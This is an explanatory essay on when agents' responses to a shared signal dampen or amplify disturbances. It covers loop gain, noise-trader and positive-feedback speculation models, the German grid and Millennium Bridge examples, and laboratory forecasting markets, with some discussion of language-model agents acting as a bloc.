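# Which AI agent behaviours dampen and which amplify each other when widely deployed

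## What does it mean for agents to dampen or amplify each other?

When many agents watch the same signal and act on it, their actions usually change the signal. Traders respond to a share price, and their orders move the price. Drivers take a road that a map shows is clear, and the road fills up. This is a feedback loop, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, amplifying or dampening the system's behaviour. Agents dampen each other when a disturbance to the shared signal shrinks as they respond to it, and amplify each other when it grows. The agents may be people, simple automatic devices or AI systems, and they need not communicate or even know that the others exist.

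In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a large language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through tools provided by the surrounding software, and observes the result. They warn that many agents may act independently on the same market price or reputation score, so that each agent's action affects the price or score the next one responds to. Economists have studied this kind of feedback among human traders for decades, and most of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

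### Prices and the people who move them

An asset's price is what a buyer pays for it today, and its fundamental value is what it is worth given the payments it will make. *Machine Spirits* (2026) places language models in an artificial market where a share pays an average dividend of 3 per period and a safe investment pays 5 per cent interest. An investor would have to put 60 into the safe investment to earn 3, so the share is also worth 60, ignoring any reward for risk. If it trades at 70, the price deviates from fundamental value by 10.

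Prices drift away from fundamental value partly because some people trade for reasons unrelated to it. Someone who buys airline shares because they enjoyed a flight is a noise trader. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) models noise traders as investors with mistaken and unpredictable beliefs.

Other traders respond to the price movement itself. Those following a positive-feedback strategy buy after a rise and sell after a fall, like a saver who opens a share account because the market has gone up all year. A negative-feedback strategy means selling after a rise and buying after a fall. For example, suppose an investor wants half her savings in shares and half in bonds, and starts with $50 in each. If her shares rise to $60, she has to sell $5 of them and buy bonds to get back to equal halves.

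Neither strategy requires an opinion about what the asset is worth. Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1990), in *Speculative Dynamics and the Role of Feedback Traders*, trace positive-feedback trading to causes such as stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level, and margin calls, which force people who bought with borrowed money to sell after a fall. For negative-feedback trading, they give the examples of profit taking and rules like the half-and-half one above. They also point out that negative feedback can slow justified price changes. When good news raises an asset's fundamental value, negative-feedback traders sell as the price rises, so it takes longer to reach its new level.

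### The loop gain

A one-line model captures the difference between damping and amplifying. Let *x* be the deviation of the signal from where it should be, for example the price minus 60. After the agents have all responded once, the next deviation is

*x*(next) = *g* × *x*(now).

The number *g* is the loop gain. Starting from a deviation of 10, four values of *g* give four kinds of behaviour:

| Loop gain | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Behaviour |
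|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 | decay |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | runaway growth |
| −0.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 0.63 | −0.31 | damped oscillation |
| −1.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 | −24.9 | growing oscillation |

A disturbance shrinks if the size of *g*, ignoring its sign, is below one, and grows if it is above one. If *g* is positive, the signal stays on one side of its proper level, and if *g* is negative, it swings from one side to the other. For example, if the proper level is 60 and the gain is −0.5, a share at 70 drops to 55, which is too far, but the new error is half the old one. With a gain of −1.2, the share drops to 48 and then jumps to 74.4. Here the agents overcorrect, which means they push in the right direction but so hard that each new error is larger than the last.

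The model describes how a disturbance starts to grow or fade, but it does not predict where a growing one stops. Real disturbances eventually stop growing, for example when traders run out of money or an exchange suspends trading.

### What determines the gain

In the simplest case, the gain is how strongly each agent responds, multiplied by how many agents respond in the same way and by how far each unit of action moves the next signal. Suppose each trader buys one extra share for every unit the price is above 60, and the next price is 60 plus 0.005 for each extra share bought. With 100 such traders, the gain is 1 × 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, and a deviation fades away. With 240, the gain is 1.2, and the price moves further and further from 60. Each trader follows the same rule in both cases, but the rule destabilises the price only when enough traders use it.

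In that example, the deviation would vanish if nobody responded. Often a deviation would persist, and the agents' effect is then added to it. Suppose the price would otherwise stay where it is, and each trader sells one share for every unit by which the price is too high, with each share sold lowering the price by 0.005. The gain becomes 1 − 0.005 × (number of traders). With 100 traders, the deviation halves each round, and with 200 it disappears in one round. With 300, the gain is −0.5, so the price overshoots and ends up half as far off in the other direction. With 440, the gain is −1.2, so the price overshoots every round and the deviation grows by 20% each time, even though every trader adopted the rule to steady the price.

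Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, make the same argument about financial markets. They expect little or no feedback when a trader is small relative to the market or when active traders hold diverse positions, but potentially destabilising price paths when a large segment of the market follows one strategy. That segment may not need to be very large. Their main example is portfolio insurance, a technique for limiting a fund's losses by selling shares as prices fall. Before the crash of October 1987, formal programs of this kind covered about 3 per cent of the value of the US stock market, though informal versions of the rule added to the selling.

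Their analogy is the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed so badly on its opening day in June 2000 that some pedestrians clung to the rails. When the bridge moved, people shifted their stance to keep their balance, which pushed it further. In later tests, the sway increased only slightly as the number of walkers rose to 156, then sharply when ten more joined. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the threshold. The bridge's total damping equals its own damping plus the number of walkers times the average effect of one walker, and that effect is negative over wide ranges of walking pace. If 156 walkers cancel the bridge's own damping, each cancels an average of 1/156 of it, far too little to notice.

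People whose footsteps are unrelated still push a bridge, on average, the way it is already moving. Danielsson and Shin thought that the crowd ended up walking in step, but Belykh and colleagues reviewed the evidence from almost 30 bridges and found little support for this. They argue that where people did fall into step, the swaying had started first. In other populations of agents, too, varied responses are no protection if they lean in one direction on average.

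Mixtures of rules work in a similar way. Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria*, describes the US stock market with two types of investor. Fundamentalists expect the gap between price and fundamental value to close, and trend followers expect it to widen. In estimates from data for 1950 to 2012, fundamentalists expect the gap after one quarter to be 0.953 times its present size, and trend followers expect it to be 1.035 times. The gain is the average of these two numbers, weighted by the share of investors who hold each view, divided by a factor that combines the interest rate with dividend growth. Ignoring that factor, the gain exceeds one when trend followers make up more than about 57 per cent of investors; a factor above one raises this threshold. Investors switch towards whichever rule has recently made more money, so the same market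 can dampen the gap in one year and amplify it in another.

The German electricity grid is a clear example of overcorrection. Its frequency, normally 50 hertz, rises when generators feed in more power than consumers use. Rules from 2005 and 2006 therefore required small generators to switch off immediately at 50.2 hertz. Solar power was negligible at the time, as Döring of the consultancy Ecofys notes, but a few years later it no longer was. The German economics ministry, BMWi, explains in *Grid-related ancillary services* that about 9 gigawatts of solar capacity would have shut down at once in sunny conditions, while the European grid's reserves could make up for a loss of 3. A surplus of 2 gigawatts, for example, would have become a shortage of 7. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, warned in 2013 that using a single threshold for many units at once could endanger the whole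 system. The German government ordered a retrofit of the old plants, and since 2012, as the engineer Bernd Engel told pv Europe, solar systems have reduced their output gradually instead of cutting out.

Delay makes overcorrection more likely. For example, agents might always try to remove the full error but act on the reading from one round earlier. If the deviation has been 10 for two rounds, they bring it to 0. In the next round they respond to the old reading of 10 and push the deviation to −10. It then moves through −10, 0, 10 and 10, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With an up-to-date reading, the same agents would have removed the deviation in one round.

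*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) calculates the stability limits for language-model agents that pass claims to each other while a verifier pushes them back towards the truth. If correction is the only force acting on the error and there is no delay, any correction strength between 0 and 2 is stable. (A strength of 1.5 gives a gain of −0.5, the damped oscillation in the table.) The upper limit falls to 1 with a delay of one round, to about 0.62 with two and to about 0.285 with five. These figures come from the equations, and Itkin's tests on actual models only partly support them. When six models estimated numbers, the errors of five varied more at the longer lag. A separate study with 400 factual questions was inconclusive about whether delay made the errors swing more or less.

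### The agent's rule, the market's feedback and the incentive

The word "feedback" is applied to both agents and markets, which causes confusion. An agent's positive- or negative-feedback strategy is how it responds after the price has moved, whereas a market's expectations feedback is how the price responds when people forecast a higher one. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) uses one market with positive expectations feedback and one with negative. The feedback is positive in a share market, because people who expect a higher price buy more, which pushes the price up. It is negative where producers decide in advance how much to supply, as pig farmers do, because expecting a high price leads them to produce more, and the extra supply brings the price down.

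A single market can contain both amplifying and dampening behaviour. *When Speculators Meet Constructors* (Bao and Hommes, 2015) models a housing market where investors who expect higher prices buy, which pushes prices up, and builders who expect higher prices build, which pushes them down. The more the builders respond, the weaker the overall feedback. A rise of 1 in the average forecast raises the price by 0.95 with no builders, by 0.86 with builders who respond a little, and by 0.71 with builders who respond more. If everyone forecasts the last price they saw, these numbers are the loop gain, and a deviation of 10 shrinks over ten rounds to about 6, 2 and 0.3. The forecasting rule is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from the environment.

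The type of feedback also affects whether agents find out that they are wrong. Hommes describes two laboratory markets in which the price lands 20/21 as far from 60 as the average forecast, on the same side of 60 in one market (positive feedback) and on the opposite side in the other (negative feedback). Suppose the price is 70 and everyone expects its gap from 60 to widen by 30 per cent, to 73. The price comes out at about 72.4 under positive feedback, so the forecasters are nearly right, but at about 47.6 under negative feedback, so they are wrong by more than 25. The gain is 1.24 in size in both markets, so the rule destabilises both, but only the forecasters in the negative-feedback market have an obvious reason to drop it. Experiments with human forecasters support this, since trend-following rules do well under positive feedback and die out under negative feedback.

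An agent's incentives can also depend on what other agents do. Actions are strategic complements if each agent gains from doing more of something when others do more of it, as when people choose the messaging app that their friends use. They are strategic substitutes if each agent gains from doing less when others do more, as when drivers choose between two roads. *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) explains how this difference changes the effect of some agents' mistakes. With complements, sensible agents do best by partly copying the mistaken ones, which magnifies the mistake. With substitutes, they do best by doing the opposite, so a few sensible agents can offset many mistaken ones.

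Economists often treat the two distinctions as one. *Individual expectations, limited rationality and aggregate outcomes* (Bao, Hommes and colleagues, 2012), for instance, equates negative expectations feedback with strategic substitutes. That is right for people who are paid for accurate forecasts, because under positive feedback each person does better to forecast higher when others do. It can be wrong for traders. If a share will make a single payout of 60, optimistic forecasts still raise its price today, but the higher price makes buying less attractive to anyone who plans to hold the share until the payout. Expectations feedback is then positive, but purchases are strategic substitutes. An incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because an investor with good reason to sell may be following a rule to buy.

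Whether a behaviour dampens or amplifies depends on the environment in which the agents carry it out. When German generators switch off at 50.2 hertz, they remove power when there is too much of it, which is a correction, though a drastic one. Many plants were also set to switch off at 49.5 hertz, when there is too little power, and there the same action makes the shortage worse. BMWi put the capacity affected at 27 gigawatts. Similarly, well-informed speculators normally steady prices, but De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989) show in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* that they can make prices more volatile when other traders are chasing trends.

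### Copies of one model

Language-model agents matter here mainly because so many of them respond in the same way. Thousands may run on one model, with similar instructions and the same incoming data. Even models from different companies were trained on much the same text.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a city or a letter of the alphabet, and counted how often two independent respondents gave the same answer. With no reward for matching or differing, two copies of the same model agreed substantially more often than two people did, for all 16 models. When the experimenters rewarded different answers, copies of a model still agreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly. Raising the temperature,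 which controls the randomness of a model's output, reduced agreement, but the models were still worse than people at giving different answers.

Naming the same city is very different from selling the same share, but the result is still a reason to expect that a thousand copies of a model will often act as a bloc, which raises the number of agents in the loop gain. It doesn't show how strongly those agents respond to a price, or whether they buy or sell when it falls.

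## Why can well-informed traders make a bubble worse?

A trader who knows that a share is worth 60 and sees it selling at 70 has a reason to sell. If enough traders know this, their sales should keep the price close to 60, so having enough informed traders should make a market stable. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this view in 1953, when he wrote that people who think speculation destabilises prices are more or less claiming that speculators lose money.

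Suppose a price swings between 50 and 70 over the year. Speculators who buy at 50 and sell at 70 make 20 per unit, and their orders raise the low price and lower the high one. To widen the swing, they would have to buy at 70 and sell at 50, which would lose 20 per unit. As De Long and colleagues describe the argument, informed traders keep prices near fundamental value by betting against mistaken traders, who lose money on those bets until they disappear from the market.

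Friedman accepted that professional speculators might make money while a changing body of amateurs lost larger sums, but he thought this unlikely. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues quote this concession at the start of *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (1987). Other economists found gaps in his argument even when nobody is making mistakes. Hart and Kreps point out in *Price Destabilizing Speculation* that speculators buy when a price is likely to rise, which is not always when it is low. Jeremy Stein showed in 1987 that the arrival of new speculators can make a price less informative to existing traders, and that this can destabilise the price even when everyone uses their information as well as possible.

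De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann published two models in 1990 that challenge Friedman in different ways. In one, informed traders push the price towards fundamental value but are too cautious to get it there, while in the other they push it further from fundamental value.

### The risk that noise traders create

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* describes a market with two assets that pay the same certain dividend, *r*, every period for ever. People can always exchange the safe asset for one unit of goods, so its price stays at 1. The other asset, which stands for shares, exists in a fixed quantity, and its price depends on what people will pay. Since both assets pay the same dividend, the fundamental value of a share is also 1.

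Investors live for two periods, in overlapping generations. The young divide their money between the two assets. One period later, when they are old, they sell their shares to the next generation and spend everything they have. A fraction μ of each generation are noise traders, who overestimate next period's share price by an amount ρ. This error varies randomly between generations, with mean ρ∗ and variance σ². The other investors know how likely each future price is, but they can't know how optimistic the next generation of noise traders will be, which is the only risk in the model.

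Both kinds of investor buy more shares when they expect a higher return and fewer when the price is more variable. The strength of their dislike of risk is γ. De Long and colleagues then solve for the price at which the young are willing to buy all the shares:

*p* = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ∗)/(1 + *r*) + μρ∗/*r* − 2γμ²σ²/[*r*(1 + *r*)²]

Suppose the dividend is 0.05 and half the investors are noise traders, who overestimate the price by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first term, 1, is the fundamental value. The second term is the effect of the noise traders' current mood. If they overestimate by 0.03 today instead of the usual 0.02, they raise the price by about 0.005. The third term is the effect of their average optimism, which adds 0.2. This effect is much larger because investors expect the optimism to continue in every later generation.

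The last term is the discount that investors require for the risk that the next generation will be gloomier. Suppose they dislike risk enough to make it 0.3. The average price is then 1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so shares sell for 10 per cent less than they are worth even though half the investors are too optimistic about them. (Investors this cautious are implausible, since the price has a standard deviation of only about 0.005, but smaller discounts work in the same way.)

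An informed investor who sees that a share at 0.9 is a bargain still won't put everything she has into it, because she has to sell one period later, when the price might be even lower. The bet would be much safer if she could wait for the noise traders' mood to recover. De Long and colleagues find that prices approach fundamental value as investors' horizons lengthen, and that the risk matters only if the noise traders' moods last about as long as those horizons or longer. Real investors may live for decades and still have short horizons. For example, a fund manager whose clients check her results every quarter may lose those clients before a correct bet pays off.

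The noise traders' errors also have to be correlated. If their errors about different shares were unrelated, and each share were a small part of the market, informed investors could cancel most of the risk by spreading their bets over many shares, and they would then correct the prices.

The model's most surprising result is that noise traders can earn more than informed investors. The average difference in return is

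ρ∗ − (1 + *r*)²[(ρ∗)² + σ²]/(2γμσ²).

In the example, an average noise trader holds five times as many shares as an average informed investor. Since shares are cheap relative to their dividends, holding more of them adds 0.02 per period to the noise traders' relative return. Their optimism raises the price they pay, which lowers that return by 0.0133. Bad timing lowers it by another 0.0033, because they buy most when other noise traders are buying too. This is the effect Friedman had in mind, and De Long and colleagues name it after him. The noise traders are still ahead by 0.0033. They would be behind by 0.0033 if they had no optimism on average, and by 0.0167 if they were twice as optimistic, because they would then push the average price up to 1.1.

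Higher returns do not make noise traders better off, because their holdings are so much riskier that an investor who understood the odds would prefer the informed strategy. Higher average returns also do not guarantee survival. De Long and colleagues warn that noise traders might have a small chance of becoming very rich and otherwise end up poor, in which case nearly all of them would eventually lose their influence, as Friedman expected.

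De Long and colleagues could not solve the model for how wealth builds up over time, so they examined imitation instead. If a few new investors in each generation switch to whichever strategy has recently earned more, the outcome depends on the initial share of noise traders. Below a threshold, about 42 per cent in the example, informed investors bet heavily against the noise traders, who earn less and dwindle. Above it, noise traders make prices so risky that few investors will bet against them, and the noise traders take over. When dividends are also uncertain, noise traders never die out under this rule, but they do if new investors take account of the risk behind past returns. De Long and colleagues conclude only that Friedman's argument is incomplete.

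The informed investors in this model are always a stabilising influence, because they buy when noise traders depress the price and sell when noise traders raise it. The remedy would therefore be to have more of them or give them more time.

### Buying ahead of the feedback traders

That remedy can fail when the other traders buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. In their second model, De Long and colleagues replace the randomly mistaken noise traders with these positive-feedback traders. Informed speculators can then profit by buying before the feedback traders, and their purchases cause the price rise that the feedback traders respond to.

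An asset trades at dates 0, 1 and 2, and makes a single payment at date 3. Both the price and the payment are measured from what they would be without any news, so a price of 10 means 10 above the old level. Good news raises the expected payment by φ. The actual payment also includes a random amount, averaging zero, that nobody can predict. The total supply of the asset is zero, so anyone who owns a unit must have bought it from a short seller, who sold it without owning it and must cover the payment at date 3.

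The notation here follows *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?* (Arnold and Brunner, 2012), which restates the model for speculators who receive accurate news. There are as many feedback traders as members of the other two groups combined.

| Group | When they learn the news | How much each wants to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback traders | never; they look only at past prices | nothing at dates 0 and 1; β × (price at date 1 − price at date 0) at date 2 |
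| Informed speculators | date 1 | whatever is most profitable at date 1; α × (φ − price) at date 2 |
| Passive investors | date 2 | −α × price at dates 0 and 1; α × (φ − price) at date 2 |

The number β measures how strongly feedback traders respond to a price rise, and α measures how strongly the other traders respond to a gap between the price and the payment they expect. The other traders respond less if they dislike risk more or if the random part of the payment varies more. One assumption of the model is that α is larger than β.

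Without informed speculators, the price stays at 0 until date 2 because nobody trading knows the news. At date 2, the passive investors learn it and are willing to pay φ. The feedback traders have seen no price rise between dates 0 and 1, so they buy nothing, and the price is exactly φ.

To find the price with informed speculators, start at date 2 and work backwards. Everyone's holdings have to add up to zero, so

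β × (price at date 1 − price at date 0) + α × (φ − price at date 2) = 0.

At date 1, the speculators already know the news, so they can work out the price at date 2. If it were going to be higher than the current price, they would buy as much as they could for a certain profit, and if it were going to be lower, they would sell. The prices at dates 1 and 2 must therefore be equal. Call this price *p*. The price at date 0 is 0, so the equation becomes β*p* + α(φ − *p*) = 0, which gives

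*p* = αφ/(α − β).

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and φ = 10, the price is 10 without informed speculators and 20 with them, so speculators who know exactly what the news is worth double the market's response to it.

Suppose that, apart from the feedback traders, half the traders are informed speculators and half are passive investors. At date 1, the price jumps to 20. The passive investors know of no reason for the jump, so they each sell 20 units short to the speculators. At date 2, the feedback traders respond to the jump by buying 10 units each. The speculators sell everything they own and go short by 10 units each, and the passive investors, who now know the news, reduce their short positions to 10 units each.

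The speculators make nothing between dates 1 and 2, because competition among them means they both buy and sell at 20. They gain at date 3, because each has sold 10 units at 20 that will pay out an average of 10 per unit. Each speculator's expected profit is 100, and the average feedback trader loses 100. This is close to the exception that Friedman allowed, in which professionals profit at the expense of amateurs, and it can happen repeatedly only if new amateurs keep arriving.

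The price reaches 20 through a feedback loop in the speculators' reasoning. If they bid the price up only to 10 at date 1, the feedback traders would push it to 15 at date 2. Knowing this, the speculators would bid 15 at date 1, which would raise the date 2 price to 17.5. The increases are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20. Each increase is β/α times the one before, so the loop gain here is 0.5. With β at 0.75 the price would be 40, and with β at 0.9 it would be 100.

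In the model, the number of speculators does not affect the price, as long as there are some. If they made up only 1 per cent of their half of the market, each would have to buy 1,980 units at date 1 to absorb what the passive investors sold. They could do so because they know the next price exactly and can borrow without limit. Real speculators would run out of credit first, so a small number of them should have a much smaller effect.

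An AI trading agent that can predict what trend followers will buy has the same reason to buy before them. So giving agents better information about an asset's value doesn't ensure that they will steady its price.

### What changes with more trading dates

Arnold and Brunner tested how far the result depends on the timetable. They add one more date at which people can trade, after the passive investors have learned the news, and they let feedback traders respond only to the latest completed price change. The result reverses:

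| Price at each trading date | Date 0 | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no informed speculators | 0 | 0 | 10 | payment |
| Original model, with informed speculators | 0 | 20 | 20 | payment |
| Extra date, no informed speculators | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Extra date, with informed speculators | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without speculators, the price now has time to overshoot. It rises to 10 at date 2, when the passive investors learn the news, and the feedback traders respond by pushing it to 15 at date 3. With speculators, it rises to 10 at date 1 and stays there, so informed trading lowers the peak by a third.

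In the last row of the table, the feedback traders still buy at date 2 because they have seen the price jump at date 1. The speculators sell to them, but this time the speculators can buy the units back at date 3 at a known price, so they take no risk and don't need a higher price to sell. By date 3 the latest price change is zero, so the feedback traders no longer want the extra units, and nobody has to be short when the uncertain payment arrives. In the original model, the speculators and passive investors must stay short until the payment, and they accept this only at a price well above 10.

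If the passive investors learn the news only at date 3, the price peaks at 10 with or without speculators, though it gets there sooner with them.

In the general version with one piece of news, the price with informed speculators is αφ/(α − β*ₖ*). Here *k* is the number of dates between the speculators learning the news and the last chance to trade, and β*ₖ* is how strongly feedback traders respond to a price change *k* dates ago. Their responses to changes at other dates don't affect the price, because it moves only once. If feedback traders ignore changes from *k* dates ago, the price doesn't overreact. If they spread the same total response over several past changes, it overreacts less. For example, if they give a weight of 0.1 to each of the last five price changes, instead of 0.5 to the latest one, and the jump is among those five, the price is 10/0.9, or about 11.1, compared with 20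 before.

This is a problem for using the model to explain long booms, such as the dotcom boom of the 1990s and the housing booms that followed, which Arnold and Brunner mention in *Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders*. If rational speculators foresaw one of these booms several years ahead, the price should have jumped as soon as they did and then stayed level. It would have jumped too far only if feedback traders were responding to price changes from years earlier. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018) cite research on the US housing market which found that buyers' expectations of future price rises were closely related to past rises. That is good evidence that people extrapolate, but the model's prediction depends on how far back they look.

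The original result returns in a weaker form if feedback traders have long memories. Suppose they respond with a strength of 0.5 to every past price change. Without informed speculators, the price goes to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and keeps rising towards 20 while trading continues. With speculators, it goes straight to 20. The speculators still produce a higher peak, but the difference shrinks with each extra trading date, and they mostly bring forward a rise that the feedback traders would have caused anyway. In the original model, trading ends before this rise can begin, so the market without speculators looks much steadier than it would with more time.

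Informed speculators can instead steady the price when feedback traders have short memories. If feedback traders respond only to the latest price change and there are no informed speculators, the price goes to 10, 15, 12.5, 8.75 and 8.1, then swings around 10 by smaller and smaller amounts. Speculators who learned the news early enough would remove these swings.

So the original result depends on timing. Feedback traders must still be responding to the speculators' price jump at the last chance to trade, and without the speculators they must have little or no time to cause a rise of their own. De Long and colleagues showed that informed traders can make a price less stable under these conditions, which refutes the claim that rational speculation always stabilises prices. Arnold and Brunner showed that modest changes to the timetable can reverse the result. Only market data can show how often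 real markets resemble either version, although some professional investors have knowingly bought into bubbles.

Arnold and Brunner's conclusions vary between versions of their work. In the paper that discusses the dotcom boom, they conclude that rational speculation most likely stabilises prices. But in their 2012 paper, they add a second piece of news. The price then overreacts to the first piece, either immediately or after the second arrives, provided that feedback traders respond more strongly to recent price changes than to older ones. The price can even fall at first when the news is good, because speculators sell the asset short to protect themselves against bad news later. In one of their examples, the response is moderate when informed speculators are either rare or common, but can become extreme at a proportion in between. Adding informed traders might therefore make a market less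 stable before making it more stable. Arnold and Brunner (2015), in *The economics of rational speculation in the presence of positive feedback trading*, conclude more mildly that rational speculation can be stabilising.

Arnold and Brunner also question whether the price of 20 is a bubble. De Long and colleagues describe it as a departure from fundamentals, but Arnold and Brunner reply that the extra 10 is a fair reward for the risk of being short when the payment arrives, so the price could reflect fundamental value. They admit that the answer partly depends on definitions. If fundamental value means the expected payment, with no allowance for risk, then 20 is twice the fundamental value, and the feedback traders who paid it can expect to lose half their money.

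## When do people in laboratory markets settle on the right price?

In a laboratory, experimenters decide what an asset is worth, so they can measure exactly how far its price strays. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, built two kinds of market that differed only in the direction in which forecasts moved the price. They recruited 78 people in Amsterdam, mostly students, and divided them into 13 groups of six. In each of 50 rounds, everyone forecast the next price, and a computer calculated it from the average forecast:

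- Positive feedback (seven markets): price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)
- Negative feedback (six markets): price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

The computer also added a small random amount to the price, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In both markets, if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, and no other shared forecast comes true.

If everyone forecasts 70, the price is (20/21) × 73 = 69.5 under positive feedback and (20/21) × 53 = 50.5 under negative feedback. Participants could earn up to half a euro per round, but earned nothing if they missed by 7 or more. Forecasters in the positive-feedback market miss by only 0.5 and earn almost the full half euro, even though the price is nearly 10 too high. Those in the negative-feedback market miss by 19.5 and earn nothing.

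### How far the prices strayed

In the negative-feedback markets, the price jumped about for roughly five rounds and then stayed close to 60. In the positive-feedback markets, it drifted or swung slowly and never settled at 60. Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse (2010), in *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets*, give the standard deviation of the price in each market, leaving out the early rounds:

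| Feedback | Rounds left out | Standard deviation of the price, by market |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | first 5 | 0.57, 0.63, 0.84, 0.93, 1.55, 2.97 |
| Positive | first 20 | 0.80, 0.82, 0.89, 2.63, 3.35, 5.96, 7.01 |

The random amount alone would produce a figure of 0.5. Three of the positive-feedback markets look almost as calm as the best negative-feedback ones, but their prices were steady at the wrong level, staying on one side of 60 for all of the last 30 rounds.

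*Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), an earlier account of the experiment, also measures how soon most forecasters in each group came within 5 per cent of the actual price. This took until round 4 under positive feedback and round 8 under negative feedback. So people in the positive-feedback markets learned to predict the price sooner, even though the price was wrong.

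Participants could not see each other's forecasts, but they made similar mistakes. Heemeijer and colleagues split the squared forecasting errors into a part shared by the whole group and a part that differed between its members. The shared part averaged more than 60 per cent of the total under both positive and negative feedback when they excluded rounds disturbed by wild forecasts (several participants admitted to typing errors). With those rounds included, it was 45 per cent under positive feedback and 55 per cent under negative feedback.

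A single extreme forecast disrupted the price more under positive feedback. It moves the price by the same amount in either market, but under positive feedback the other forecasters followed the price, which made the swings larger in some groups. Under negative feedback, the disturbance was never large enough to destabilise the price.

### Why the forecasting rule matters

The direction of the feedback alone cannot explain these results. If everyone forecast the last price, the loop gain would be 20/21 in one market and −20/21 in the other. The price would approach 60 equally fast in both markets, with a gap of 10 shrinking to 9.5, then to 9.1, and taking 14 rounds to halve. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, which repeats the experiment with language models, explains that 20/21 was chosen to make convergence slow enough to show how people's expectations develop.

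People in the negative-feedback markets did far better than this. One way to do so is to average your last forecast with the last price. Someone who forecast 70 and then saw a price of 50.5 would next forecast 60.2, which is almost exactly right because the forecast was too high by about as much as the price was too low. In the positive-feedback market, the forecast of 70 and the price of 69.5 are both too high, so averaging them barely helps. If everyone used this rule, the gap between their forecasts and the right price would shrink by about 98 per cent per round under negative feedback and by about 2 per cent under positive feedback. In the negative-feedback market that Heemeijer and colleagues examined most closely, most people seem to have made a forecast of this kind in the third round.

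In the positive-feedback markets, many people followed the trend instead. A simple trend rule is

forecast = last price + γ × (last price − the price before it).

With γ = 0.5, someone who has just seen the price rise by 2 expects it to rise by another 1. Just over half of the 78 participants used rules simple enough to estimate γ directly. Among them, Anufriev and colleagues found that γ differed clearly from zero for 15 of the 21 who faced positive feedback, with values between 0.28 and 0.97, but for only 3 of the 19 who faced negative feedback. Two of those three expected price changes to reverse.

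If everyone used the trend rule with γ = 1 in the positive-feedback market, the price would swing around 60 in cycles of about 29 rounds, each half the size of the one before. Prices in the more volatile groups looked much like this. Under negative feedback, any γ above 1/40 makes the price unstable, so every trend-following rule that Anufriev and colleagues list for the positive-feedback markets would destabilise a negative-feedback market if everyone used it.

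However, much of the contrast between markets with negative and positive feedback can arise even if people forecast the same way in both. In his *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback”*, the economist Oliver Kirchkamp tries a single rule in both markets, which averages the previous forecast with a mild extrapolation of recent prices. Deviations from the right price eventually shrink by about a third per round under negative feedback, but by only about 5 per cent under positive feedback. But the rule of repeating the last price works equally well in both markets.

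Kirchkamp also asked how much depended on the number 20/21. In *Positive Expectations Feedback Experiments and Number Guessing Games*, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008) ran six positive-feedback markets with a factor of 2/3 instead. The price was 20 plus two-thirds of the average forecast, so the right price was still 60. All six markets converged quickly. With this factor, even if people only repeat the last price, the gap between the price and 60 shrinks by 87 per cent in five rounds, compared with 22 per cent when the factor is 20/21.

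Sharper incentives and full information did not make prices converge. Sonnemans and Tuinstra kept the factor of 20/21 in another 12 markets but paid 3 euros per round to the most accurate forecaster and nothing to the rest. In half of these markets, they also told participants the exact price formula. Prices still did not converge, and some people submitted forecasts of 999 or 1,000, which pushed the price far from the right level. Weakening the feedback did make prices converge, but in this model of a share market, a factor of 2/3 implies an interest rate of 50 per cent per round. The stronger feedback is closer to a market where people buy mainly because they expect to sell at a higher price.

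The two kinds of feedback also lead to different outcomes when the right price changes. Bao and colleagues changed it suddenly during their 2012 experiment. According to the summary in *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024), prices under negative feedback converged quickly, while those under positive feedback reacted too little at first and too much later.

### Bubbles in the laboratory

In 2008, Hommes, Sonnemans, Tuinstra and van de Velden published an experiment with much larger deviations. Six people again forecast the price of a share with an average dividend of 3, at an interest rate of 5 per cent. This time they had to look two rounds ahead, because an investor who buys a share today cares about its price tomorrow:

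price today = (average forecast of tomorrow's price + 3) / 1.05

Participants forecast tomorrow's price before they knew today's. Dividing by 1.05 is the same as multiplying by 20/21, so the feedback was as strong as in the other experiment. According to *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (2012), participants could enter any forecast from 0 to 1,000. Many markets had bubbles and crashes, and Sonnemans and Tuinstra report that prices reached almost 16 times the fundamental value of 60. If everyone forecasts 1,000, the price is 955, or 15.9 times 60, so the largest bubbles seem to have grown until they hit the limit on forecasts.

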